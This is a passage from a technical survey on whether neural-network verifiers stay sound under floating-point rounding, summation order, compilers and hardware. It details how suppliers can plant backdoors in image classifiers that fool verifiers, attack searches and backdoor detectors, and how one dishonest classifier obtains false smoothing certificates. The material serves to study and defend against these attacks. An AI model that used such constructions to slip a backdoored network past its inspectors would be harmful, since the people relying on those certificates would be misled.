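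A weight of 10^17 would look odd to anyone inspecting the network, but MIPVerify gave wrong results almost as often when the weight was replaced by a product of moderate weights spread over 20 or 50 layers.

### A backdoor in a digit classifier

Zombori and colleagues then used the switch to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a trigger chosen by the attacker. They added it to the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported 4.38%. The trigger is a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This pixel is always 0 in MNIST images.

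The modified network adds 1,000 to each of the classifier's ten class scores to make them all positive. A layer added after the classifier's last layer then holds two copies of the scores, one in the original order and one shifted by one place. The switch subtracts 2,000 from one copy, and the ReLU turns that copy into zeros. The final layer adds the two copies together, so the scores keep their original order unless the trigger is present. When it is, the scores are shifted, and the network reads a 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0.

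The altered network still classified 98.11% of the test images correctly, the same as the original. Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify on it with Gurobi at radius 0.1, and the verifier reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, also the same as for the original. Adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have a counterexample in the ball. The true figure was 100%, because raising one pixel to just above 0.05, a change well inside the ball, makes every correct prediction wrong.

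Ordinary searches for counterexamples did better than the verifier. A search that follows the gradient found counterexamples for more than 30% of the images, and one that starts from random points found them for more than 90%. The attacker can defeat these searches too. When Zombori and colleagues replaced the single pixel with a 3 × 3 corner pattern in which about half of the pixels must be bright and the others dark, both searches succeeded on less than 3% of the images, no more than on the clean classifier.

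They also tried four other verifiers, with little tuning, and call the results preliminary. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, gave the right answer on the small network but could not read the convolutional one. On the backdoored classifier, nnenum wrongly certified 180 of 980 images and RefinePoly wrongly certified 33 of 980. Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 images, but its bounds included infinities and "Not a Number" values, which suggest an ordinary programming bug. Szász and colleagues later ran broader tests on such networks.

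### Adding noise to the weights

The attack needs two huge weights that cancel exactly. Zombori and colleagues prevent this cancellation, with little computation, by replacing every parameter w with a random value between w − ε|w| and w + ε|w|. With ω = 2^54 and ε = 10^−9, the two large terms then typically differ by millions, so the bias of 1 no longer matters.

The difference is about equally likely to be negative or positive. If it is negative, C is 0 for every input, so the backdoor never activates. If it is positive, the switch still works, but its output is a large number that does not depend on a rounding error, so the verifier can detect it. An inspector can repeat the test with fresh noise until the positive case has very likely occurred. Alternatively, the inspector can approve only the noisy copy, which is safe even if the noise has disabled an undetected backdoor.

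An honestly trained network hardly reacts to such noise. The clean classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11% at ε = 10^−6 and 10^−9, and its adversarial error stayed at 4.38%. For the backdoored classifier, Zombori and colleagues picked noisy copies in which the switch still worked and ran MIPVerify on them:

| Noise level ε | Test images for which MIPVerify revealed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 75.85% |
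| 10^−6 | 91.03% |
| 10^−9 | 98.3% |

Any of these rates is enough for an inspector to judge whether the network as a whole is sound, because a clean network would have shown about 4%. The rates are less reassuring for someone relying on the certificate for one particular image, since even at the best setting, 1.7% of the images had a counterexample that MIPVerify did not report.

Zombori and colleagues offer the noise as a defence against this one attack and conjecture that others are possible. They expect that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition. They also considered running the verifier at a higher precision than the network, but concluded that this would only allow the reverse attack, in which the designer builds a network to produce a rounding error that the more precise verifier misses. In their view, a reliable verifier has to model every detail of how the network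 runs. If a parallel machine may group a sum in different ways, the verdict has to hold for all of them.

### Certificates computed from a formula

MIPVerify is a large program that calls an even larger one. Some certifiers only evaluate a short formula, and the simplest formula belongs to the linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes by the sign of w·x + b. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. The Euclidean distance from x to that surface is

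R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

and the prediction cannot change within that distance. For example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), w·x + b is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so R = 4. Moving x by 4 directly against w leads to (0.6, 0.8), which lies on the boundary.

The formula is sound and complete in real arithmetic, so R is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. If the computer rounds R up at all, the certified ball reaches past the boundary and contains inputs of the other class. Jin and colleagues designed a search for such inputs. It moves from x straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then samples thousands of neighbouring points by shifting each coordinate by at most two floating-point steps. It looks for a point that changes the class and is still within the radius.

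Measuring the distance also involves rounding, so they used two standards of success. Under the weak one, the distance as ordinary software computes it must not exceed the certified radius. Under the strong one, a guaranteed upper limit on the distance must not exceed it. They applied the search to untouched inputs and obtained these success rates:

| Target | Weak standard | Strong standard |
|---|---|---|
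| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 features | levels off near 50% | levels off near 5% |
| 45 linear support vector machines, one per pair of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, certified by β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons and positive weights, certified with Gurobi | 60.76% | not tested |
| The same size of network, trained normally, certified with Gurobi | 15.83% | not tested |

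The 50% figure arises because the attack can only exploit a computed radius that is too large. This happens about half of the time, as one would expect if rounding up and rounding down are equally likely.

The strong standard gives more meaningful numbers because a "counterexample" under the weak one may lie just outside the ball. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the measured distance was 333.6087764918924. Under the strong standard, the search succeeded on only 11 of the 45 digit classifiers, and on at most a few images for each. Jin and colleagues also report rounding errors as large as 1,000 in a computed radius, but they chose weights and inputs for which the radius is around 10^17.

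The neural networks needed a different procedure because their verifiers only accept or reject a given radius and do not compute one. Jin and colleagues moved each test image towards another class in steps of 10^−5 until the prediction flipped. They then asked the verifier to certify the original image for exactly the distance moved. A sound verifier must reject this request, since the moved image is in the ball. The Gurobi-based verifier accepted 1,531 of 9,671 such requests on the normally trained network. This is about the hardest case for a solver with tolerances, because the moved image is on the edge of the ball and has only just crossed the decision boundary. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a certificate at a standard radius such as 0.1 would be false.

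The problem is easy to fix for linear classifiers. Jin and colleagues computed lower and upper limits on R with outward rounding and certified only the lower limit, which reduced their attack's success rate on the random classifiers to 0% under both standards. This protects only the certifier's computation, so rounding when the network runs still requires the separate bound that Murray subtracts from the margin.

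### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also ends in a formula, but it gets the number to put in by experiment. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2, the smoothed prediction stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

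R = σ · Φ^−1(p),

where Φ^−1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certifier estimates p from, say, 100,000 noisy copies and uses a statistical lower limit, so that the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The method needs no knowledge of what happens inside the base classifier, and this made it the only one that scaled to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, examined it.

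The theorem relies on two nearby inputs producing mostly the same noisy copies, so that the votes at one input carry information about the votes at the other. Voráček and Hein noticed that floating-point addition leaves traces of the original input in the last bits of the copy. Their base classifier checks for these traces by taking a noisy value v and outputting 1 if (v − a) + a equals v exactly in floating point, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255, or about 0.82.

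If a noisy value near 0.1 came from the input a, the noise was about −0.72. In the 64-bit format, numbers near 0.72 are eight times as far apart as numbers near 0.1, so the last three bits of the sum are zeros, and subtracting a and adding it back changes nothing. If the value came from the input 0 instead, its last three bits are arbitrary, the subtraction rounds them away, and the test usually fails.

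Almost all noisy copies of the input a pass the test. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, a simple statistical lower bound on the probability of passing is p ≈ 0.994, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26. But the input 0 is only 0.82 away, and only 46% of its copies pass, so its smoothed class is 0. The certificate is therefore false by a wide margin, and a tighter bound increases the error by raising the radius to 1.9.

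The effect is stronger in images because each pixel adds evidence about which image a noisy copy came from. Voráček and Hein estimate a probability of up to 99% that one pixel value in a noisy copy could also have come from a slightly different image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the probability that half of them all fit both images is about 2 × 10^−7. The other image could therefore probably have produced none of 100,000 noisy copies. Without knowledge of the base classifier, the votes at one image carry almost no information about its neighbour.

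They used this to build a classifier that memorises 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard smoothing certified all of them at radius 3, although every one had a counterexample within distance 1. A company could pass an official robustness test by combining such a classifier with a normal network and using the memorising classifier only near images from a known or leaked test set. For ordinary trained networks, they found no substantial difference between standard and sound certificates, so the danger shown so far comes from dishonest suppliers rather than accidents.

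Jin and colleagues reported false smoothing certificates on an ordinary small network, with a success rate of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect the method, which counted a simple majority of noisy votes as proof that the class had changed. Because it tried 1,000 candidates per image, some would win a majority by chance. The published rates fit that suspicion. When Jin and colleagues raised the number of noisy copies from 100 to 10,000, the success rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79% at the highest noise level and from 8.81% to 0.38% at a lower one. More copies should make chance majorities rarer, but they should not reduce rounding errors in the certificate this much.

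The repair by Voráček and Hein samples noisy pixel values directly instead of adding noise to the image. Image pixels have 256 possible levels. If the smoothed classifier first rounds every noisy pixel to a whole level, there are only finitely many possible results, and exact arithmetic can give the probability of each in advance. The certifier then draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding level. The method assumes only a source of fair coin tosses. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, the probability that every draw is correct exceeds 0.999996.

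This adds little time if the certifier reuses the same noise for all images. A CIFAR-10 image then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With fresh noise for every image, the time rises to 31.70 seconds, and on ImageNet it rises from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Reuse keeps each certificate valid, but failures on different images are no longer independent. The share of certified images barely changes. On the false example, the sound method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the input at 0.82. Inputs without fixed levels, such as sensor readings, need either slower sampling or a small reduction in the radius.

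The theorem holds for any base classifier. Unlike the other certificates in this section, a smoothing certificate is therefore not invalidated by rounding inside the network, provided that the same program runs in deployment and its outputs do not depend on earlier inputs.

### Safe bounds and exact solvers

The mathematics needed to fix rounding errors in MILP-based verifiers predates the verifiers. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) gives an example that contains only small integers but on which many leading solvers failed, so such failures do not require weights of 10^17. The paper's remedy keeps the fast floating-point solver and checks its results with a few extra calculations.

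Suppose that a branch of the search requires the minimum of c·x, which could be the margin, subject to A·x ≥ b and to limits ℓ ≤ x ≤ u on every variable. Take any vector y without negative entries and let r = c − Aᵀy. Every permitted x then satisfies

c·x = y·(A·x) + r·x ≥ y·b + Σ_j min(r_j·ℓ_j, r_j·u_j).

This holds for every such y. The solver's approximate answer supplies a y that makes the right-hand side nearly as large as possible, and errors in y can only weaken the bound. The program then evaluates the right-hand side with all rounding directed downwards. If the result is still positive, the branch contains no counterexample. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* presents a more general formula by Jansson that reduces to this one when all the limits are finite, in which case the amount of computation grows with the square of the problem size.

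For the switch neuron with ω = 2^54, this kind of rounding gives ω + 1 ≤ 2^54 + 4, so the upper bound on the input to C is 4, while the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose but positive, so the verifier would have to keep the neuron and continue searching.

Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bounds guarantee that the solver loses no solution, as long as every variable has rigorous limits of reasonable size. If a network's input region is bounded, outward-rounded interval arithmetic supplies rigorous limits for every neuron. However, a designer who uses enormous weights can make these limits too large. The verifier then remains sound, but the safe bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

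Exact solvers allow no tolerance. Doing every step in fractions would be slow, but *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) notes that a solver often needs only a safe bound for a branch, which it can get by correcting an approximate solution. The open-source solver SCIP has offered an exact mode since version 10.0, released in November 2025. According to Hojny and colleagues, this mode stores the problem as fractions, simplifies it in exact arithmetic, computes most bounds in floating point with directed rounding, and calls an exact linear-programming solver when those bounds fail. Of 350 benchmark cases that at least one of their settings solved within two hours, the exact mode solved 161 and the normal mode 342. Hojny and colleagues estimate that the exact mode is typically around ten times slower, partly because it still lacks many of the usual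 speed-ups.

Exact arithmetic does not rule out programming errors. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) gives this as the reason for an exact solver to also write a proof that a separate program can check.

Most verifiers have adopted neither remedy. *FocusBranch* (November 2026) calls Gurobi the standard choice for complete verification and uses it too, although its soundness theorem assumes a sound solver. The solver is interchangeable in principle, but replacing Gurobi with the verifier α,β-CROWN made the method ten times slower on the smallest network in the benchmark, about the same slowdown as SCIP's exact mode causes on general problems. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a verifier in which a program using exact fractions would check every step that discards part of the search. It supports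 the proposal with a worked example and makes no claims about performance.

Jia and Rinard (2020) thought a solver with directed rounding was more practical than an exact solver, which would also need exact presolve bounds. They pointed out that an exact result applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

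## Precision, summation order and hardware in deployment

A verdict that holds in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, so Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the exact output for every input in the region, while a practically sound one computes bounds that contain every output the deployment environment can produce. The environment includes everything that affects rounding, such as the number format, the libraries and the chip.

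Let F(x) be the set of outputs the deployed network can produce for an input x. F(x) has one member if the environment always rounds the same way, and several if rounding varies from run to run.

Theoretical and practical soundness do not imply each other. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 when the terms are added from left to right. Bounds of [1, 1] are therefore theoretically but not practically sound, while bounds of [0, 0] are practically but not theoretically sound. How much this matters for networks depends on which values F(x) contains on real machines.

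### Why one network gives many outputs

BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), which dates from 1979, is the standard interface for matrix operations. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* that BLAS defines the inputs and outputs of each operation but not the order of the steps. An implementation can use "any algorithm that produces results close enough" to those of a textbook method. Libraries use this freedom to split matrices into blocks that fit the processor's cache, and the block size determines how the terms of each sum are grouped.

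Even adding 10,000 copies of 0.0001 can give different results on different GPUs. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) computed this sum, which is exactly 1, as a matrix product. An Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905, because the software selects a different routine for each chip.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on fixed inputs in 75 machine configurations, 64 with only CPUs and 11 with GPUs. The same model and input produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities.

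Each CPU machine always repeated its own result, but across machines there were between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model. Most of the differences came from instructions that process several numbers at once, because a processor with wider instructions adds the terms in larger groups. The number of cores also mattered, because with more cores, each core's share of the work can become too small for the widest instructions. Some processors whose results differed on 2 cores therefore matched on 16. Someone who rents a larger version of the same cloud machine may also get different results.

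On GPUs, no two machines produced the same results, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same machine. Schlögl and colleagues traced this to the way TensorFlow chooses a convolution algorithm. Just before the first inference, TensorFlow times each available algorithm once and picks the fastest for each layer. Small delays elsewhere in the computer can change which algorithm it picks. In 33 runs on one P100 GPU, TensorFlow chose six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs.

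Using 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Across a set of CPUs, one classifier produced nine different outputs in 32-bit arithmetic, four in 64-bit, and only three in 16-bit, where coarse rounding hides many small differences. All these experiments used one version of TensorFlow and its drivers, with no other load on the machine, so outputs probably vary more in ordinary deployments.

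Batching is another source of variation. Language-model services process requests from several users together, and the size of the batch can change how the GPU divides up a sum, so the output can depend on how busy the service is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that this dependence is a primary reason most language-model services give varying answers to the same prompt.

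The variation remains under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that outputs were much more consistent in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit formats. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit formats. They then recomputed the last layer in 32 bits whenever the most probable token led by a small margin. On one type of GPU, this raised the rate of exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared for batches of eight or more.

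### Interval arithmetic covers only the order it follows

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is the usual way to make a verifier theoretically sound in floating point. Szász and colleagues prove that it is also safe for a network that performs the same operations as the verifier in the same order and format, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If both operands lie within their intervals, their rounded sum lies between the sum of the lower limits, rounded down, and the sum of the upper limits, rounded up. This holds at every step, so the final interval contains the network's computed output.

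The guarantee fails for other orders. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with three numbers whose exact sum is 2^53 + 2:

| Order | Result in 64-bit arithmetic | Bounds from 64-bit interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

A verifier that uses the second order makes no rounding error and returns the tightest possible bounds on the exact sum. A network that uses the first order produces 2^53, which lies outside those bounds. If the verifier had used the first order, its bounds would have covered both the exact sum and 2^53.

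A difference in number format can cause the same failure. Interval arithmetic in 64 bits bounds 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 by [1, 1], which excludes the 32-bit result, 0. This combination of a 64-bit verifier, such as MIPVerify, and a 32-bit network is the common one. A 32-bit verifier that rounds its bounds outwards is safe for a 64-bit network that performs the operations in the same order. Every 32-bit number is also a 64-bit number, so the bounds still contain every 64-bit result.

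One possible repair is to compute the bounds for the worst summation order, but sorting the terms does not always find that order. For example, adding 2^53, 2 and 1 from largest to smallest in 64-bit arithmetic gives 2^53 + 4, because the exact sum, 2^53 + 3, is halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up. Adding them from smallest to largest gives the same result. But (2^53 + 1) + 2 gives 2^53 + 2, because the 1 is lost to rounding before the 2 is added, so a verifier that tried only the two sorted orders would miss the smallest result.

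Trying every summation order is infeasible for a real layer. There are 3 ways to group three terms, about 34 million ways to group ten, and more than 10^2,000 ways to group the 784 terms that a neuron may receive from a small digit image. These counts do not prove that the worst order is hard to find, since a method might find it without checking most of them. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic and its variants are not practically sound. They also argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness, but this remains a conjecture.

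### Networks with a switch for the environment

A supplier who controls the weights can use these differences to make a network's behaviour depend on the arithmetic precision used to run it. For example, a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The supplier can design the rest of the network to behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0, so a verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic misses the bad behaviour.

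A switch that depends on summation order can compute 2^53 + 1 + 1 − 2^53 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The result is 0 if the machine adds from left to right and 2 if it adds the two small terms first. Two machines with the same number format, such as a CPU and a GPU, can therefore set the switch differently. Unlike the neuron that Zombori and colleagues built, these switches work even against a verifier that computes the exact output.

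Szász and colleagues added switches of this kind to a digit classifier. In environments where the switch stays off, the altered networks classify 98.11% of the test images correctly, the same as the clean classifier that Zombori and colleagues used. Where it turns on, accuracy drops to 0.11%, far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, because the altered networks are designed to give wrong answers.

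All the well-known verifiers tested, in ten configurations, were vulnerable to at least some of the new attacks. Some configurations detected the easier networks, but only by luck. The table above shows how this can happen. A verifier that adds in the order (2^53 + 1) + 1 gets an interval wide enough to include the bad behaviour, so it does not certify the network. It would miss a switch built around a different order.

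The network with the hardest order-based switch did not misbehave in any environment that Szász and colleagues tested. They still count certifying it as a verifier failure, which is reasonable under their definition if the deployment environment may use any summation order. BLAS permits the order that triggers the switch, and a future library or chip could use it. For a user who runs one fixed machine and software version, however, a certificate for this network may well be true.

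Anyone who tested the network after deployment would also notice an accuracy of 0.11%. A more careful attacker could make the network misbehave only when it runs in the right environment and the input contains a trigger, such as the bright pixel in the earlier backdoor. Tests on ordinary images would then not reveal the attack in either environment.

### Disagreement in unaltered networks

An honestly trained network has no such switch, so its predictions can differ between environments only where the margin between the top two scores is tiny. If no score differs by more than D between two environments, the margin differs by at most 2D, so the predictions agree wherever the margin exceeds 2D. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless until it changes the leading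 diagnosis or answer.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured D for deep-learning compilers, which translate a network into fast code for a particular chip. They compared three image classifiers before and after compilation, using three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs differed in every setting, but always by less than 10^−6, and none of the 100 randomly selected test inputs per classifier changed class.

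Such a test finds only common disagreements. Schlögl and colleagues searched for uncommon ones and reported a clothing image that two Intel processors label "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labels it "Coat". They found that natural images rarely change class this way.

Möller, Pirch and colleagues made the search harder by requiring every result to be a valid image with 256 brightness levels. They looked for images that get different classes from the same network when only the matrix library changes. Their method starts from a test image and uses gradients to pull it towards one class on the first library and towards another class on the second. The opposing pulls bring it close to the decision boundary. They tested six libraries in pairs, with 1,024 starting images per pair for the two smaller datasets and 128 for ImageNet:

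| Libraries compared | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPU libraries | 16–22% | 9–18% | 27–44% |
| A CPU library and Nvidia's GPU library | 17–24% | 95–96% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of starting images for which the search succeeded. The CPU versions apparently all used the same code for convolutions, so only their fully connected layers differed. The GPU version used separate convolution code, which probably explains the much higher rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Fashion MNIST network has no convolutions.

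The experiment did not test a verifier, but if a certified ball contains one of these images, the certificate is false for at least one of the two libraries. Because the images can be saved as ordinary files, an attacker could submit them to a real system, which was not possible with the changes of 10^−7 that Jia and Rinard used.

In some networks, the prediction can change even when the image, library and machine stay the same. GPU programs often let threads add their partial results to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of addition depends on timing. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied this effect without changing any weights.

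The first experiment used a linear classifier with 1,000 features and inputs exactly on the decision boundary, where the computed value should be 0. In 1,000 identical runs on an H100 GPU, the computed value varied by up to about 0.9 × 10^−9 in either direction. Systematically trying different summation orders produced a range about three times as wide. Repeating a test many times on one machine may therefore miss the worst result. Some misclassifications appeared only once in a thousand runs.

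Other programs on the same GPU also affect the timing. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in the background and searched for a matrix size that pushed the classifier towards a chosen class. For inputs close enough to the decision boundary, the attack succeeded at least 82.7% of the time. An attacker who shares a cloud GPU with the victim might therefore influence a prediction without changing the network or its input. The attack failed for inputs so far from the boundary that no summation order could change the class.

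They then tested graph neural networks, which classify items by combining information from their neighbours. The standard PyTorch library for these networks adds the neighbours' values in no fixed order. On 500 scientific papers in a citation network, 100 trained models classified an average of 405 correctly with unmodified inputs. The worst order found by a search reduced this average to 402.

The effect was larger after an ordinary attack had moved the inputs towards the boundary. In one such case, the background workload reduced the average number of correct answers from 316 to 303. Shanmugavelu and colleagues report a maximum accuracy drop of 4.6%, although these averages differ by 2.6 percentage points. By either figure, a robustness test that ignores summation order somewhat overstates the network's safety.

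The size of the problem depends on the operations in the network. Schlögl and colleagues found no timing effects of this kind in their convolutional classifiers, where results varied between runs because of the choice of algorithm. Murray searched unaltered networks without success, which is also reassuring for certificates at ordinary radii.

### Compilers and chips as triggers

Compilers often reorder and combine operations to save time. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the compiler replaces a network's computation of ((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1·x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic but can round differently. If someone verifies the network before compiling it, the certificate does not cover the compiled program that actually runs.

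Chen and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that exploits this difference. The trigger has no effect until the network is compiled, and four backdoor detectors miss the backdoor in the uncompiled network. Once an official, unmodified compiler has compiled the network, the trigger works every time, while predictions on clean inputs stay the same. The attack works by amplifying the tiny numerical change that compilation introduces, using an activation layer in the middle of the network. It succeeded on six models, with three compilers and two kinds of hardware.

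They also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained networks. In 31, they found patterns that can make the compiled model's prediction differ from the original's, although nobody is known to have planted them. The search started from inputs on which the two highest scores were almost equal, so the 31% is a poor guide to how often the predictions would differ in normal use.

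The hardware that runs a network can trigger a backdoor in it. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues choose one image, adjust the weights until it lies almost on the decision boundary, and search for small changes to the network that make two GPUs classify the image differently. They tested three ImageNet classifiers on five Nvidia GPU setups, with 100 attempts for each pair of setups. In 32-bit arithmetic, the attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for every pair except one, whose two setups gave identical results for one of the networks. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

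This attack works for only a few chosen images per network, and its success rate falls as the number of images grows. Even so, an engineer who investigated a failure in a common way, by rerunning the image on a development machine, would get the correct class and find nothing wrong.

### Fixing the environment or covering all of it

A user can try to make F(x) smaller. TensorFlow has an option that selects the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, so the choice doesn't change between runs. Schlögl and colleagues warn that two machines may still produce different outputs, because different GPUs support different algorithms. *TAO* (2025) describes libraries that aim for identical results across GPUs, but notes that they are slower and take considerable engineering work. Converting the network to integer arithmetic reportedly removes all the deviations.

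If the environment is fixed, a verifier could follow that environment's exact order of operations, and interval arithmetic would then be practically sound. The order is often undocumented, but tools such as FPRev can determine it by experiment. The certificate would cover only that environment. A library update, a different chip or a different number of cores could invalidate it, so the user would have to check the order again and perhaps reverify the network.

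Hiding the disagreement from attackers takes less effort than removing it. Möller, Pirch and colleagues add tiny noise to each input, generated from the input and a secret key, so that an attacker cannot precisely target inputs on which two libraries disagree. The noise reduced the success rate of their search for such inputs to at most 0.69% and did not affect test accuracy. However, the libraries still disagree near the boundary, so the noise does not make a certificate more reliable.

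The alternative is to use error bounds that hold for every summation order, which avoids searching for the worst one, although these bounds may be looser. In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, built on an algorithm that accounts for the effect of order on floating-point sums. According to Szász, they are the only verifiers that can bound the group's environment-dependent backdoors. The work was still being prepared for publication, and the announcement included no figures for running time or for how many ordinary networks the verifiers can certify.

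## Programming errors in verifiers and how they are found

A verifier that bounds rounding errors for every summation order can still issue a false certificate if its code has a bug. Such bugs are as hard to notice as rounding errors in a solver, because a certificate usually comes with nothing the user can check. A user who doubts a certificate can search for a counterexample, but attacks often miss counterexamples that exist, as they did with the corner-pattern backdoor of Zombori and colleagues.

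A faulty verifier can also be right most of the time. On the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested at radius 0.1, a program that certified every image without any calculation would have been wrong on only 4.38% of them.

Developers therefore compare verifiers with each other. If two disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply an input, and running the network on that input usually shows which verifier is wrong. This doesn't help with the hardest problems, which often only one verifier can solve. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoundnessBench* that earlier benchmarks had no known answers for such problems. They built test networks with planted counterexamples and found bugs in three well-known verifiers.

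### Where the errors arise

A verifier needs a rule for bounding each operation a network can contain. A mistake in one rule affects only networks that use that operation, and sometimes only those that use it with unusual settings. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The mistake was in the rule for average pooling, which slides a window over a layer's values and averages the values in each window. The library treated the window's width (the kernel size) and the distance it moves at each step (the stride) as equal, and gave no warning when they were not.

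Suppose that an average-pooling layer receives the values a, b, c, d and e, with a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 3. The network averages a with b, and d with e. A verifier that wrongly uses a stride of 2 averages a with b, and c with d. It still produces the right number of outputs, so nothing crashes. But its bounds do not depend on e, so it can miss a counterexample that works by changing e.

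A branch-and-bound verifier can wrongly certify a network if a bug makes it skip a branch. For example, for the two-neuron network with margin 1 − |x|, the input range at x = 0.2 with radius 0.9 is [−0.7, 1.1]. Splitting this range at zero gives [−0.7, 0] and [0, 1.1]. The margin is at least 0.3 on [−0.7, 0], so a verifier that skips [0, 1.1] certifies the network, even though x = 1.1 is a counterexample with margin −0.1.

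Errors can also occur when a verifier reads the network and the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the first version of the property language VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each tool's developers wrote their own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax, so a tool could misread a property and prove the wrong statement. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict typing and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

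Many verifiers also pass part of the work to an external solver, and *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warned that the solver's floating-point arithmetic can cause wrong answers. The code that connects the verifier to the solver can be faulty too. Zhou and colleagues showed that Marabou had issued false certificates for two types of network. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the cause remains unknown.

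General-purpose verifiers make mistakes as well: when Manino and colleagues ran verifiers for C programs on neural-network code, 3% of the verdicts were wrong.

### Planting a counterexample

SoundnessBench contains 26 small networks. For each one, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and randomly assigned each to one of two classes. The perturbation balls around these inputs had a radius of 0.2 or 0.5 and did not overlap. In ten of the balls they chose a point to plant as a counterexample, which differs from the centre by at least 98% of the radius in every coordinate and so lies near a corner. The other ten balls have no planted point, so a developer who runs the benchmark cannot assume that every certificate is false.

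The network then has to learn to misclassify the planted points and to classify the rest of each ball correctly. These goals conflict, and the training minimises the sum of one loss for each. The loss for a planted point is

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_right is the score of the correct class and s_wrong is the score of the class that the network should wrongly predict. If these scores are 0.30 and 0.25, the loss is 0.06. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the loss is zero, and the training no longer tries to increase the lead.

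Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no such cap, so it keeps rewarding a larger lead. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the planted point easier for attacks to find. They compared the two losses on four convolutional networks, training each five times. Of the ten counterexamples planted in each network, attacks missed an average of at most 1.2 with cross-entropy and between 5.8 and 10 with the capped loss.

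The other loss comes from adversarial training. In every epoch (one pass through the training data), an attack searches each ball for a point that the network classifies badly, and the network trains on the points it finds. Normally the training uses only the newest points. Here that failed, because learning the newest points often made the network misclassify older ones again. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the points from the most recent 300 epochs and trained on all of them. The size of this sliding window made a large difference on the same four networks:

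| Epochs in the window | Average number of hidden counterexamples, out of 10 |
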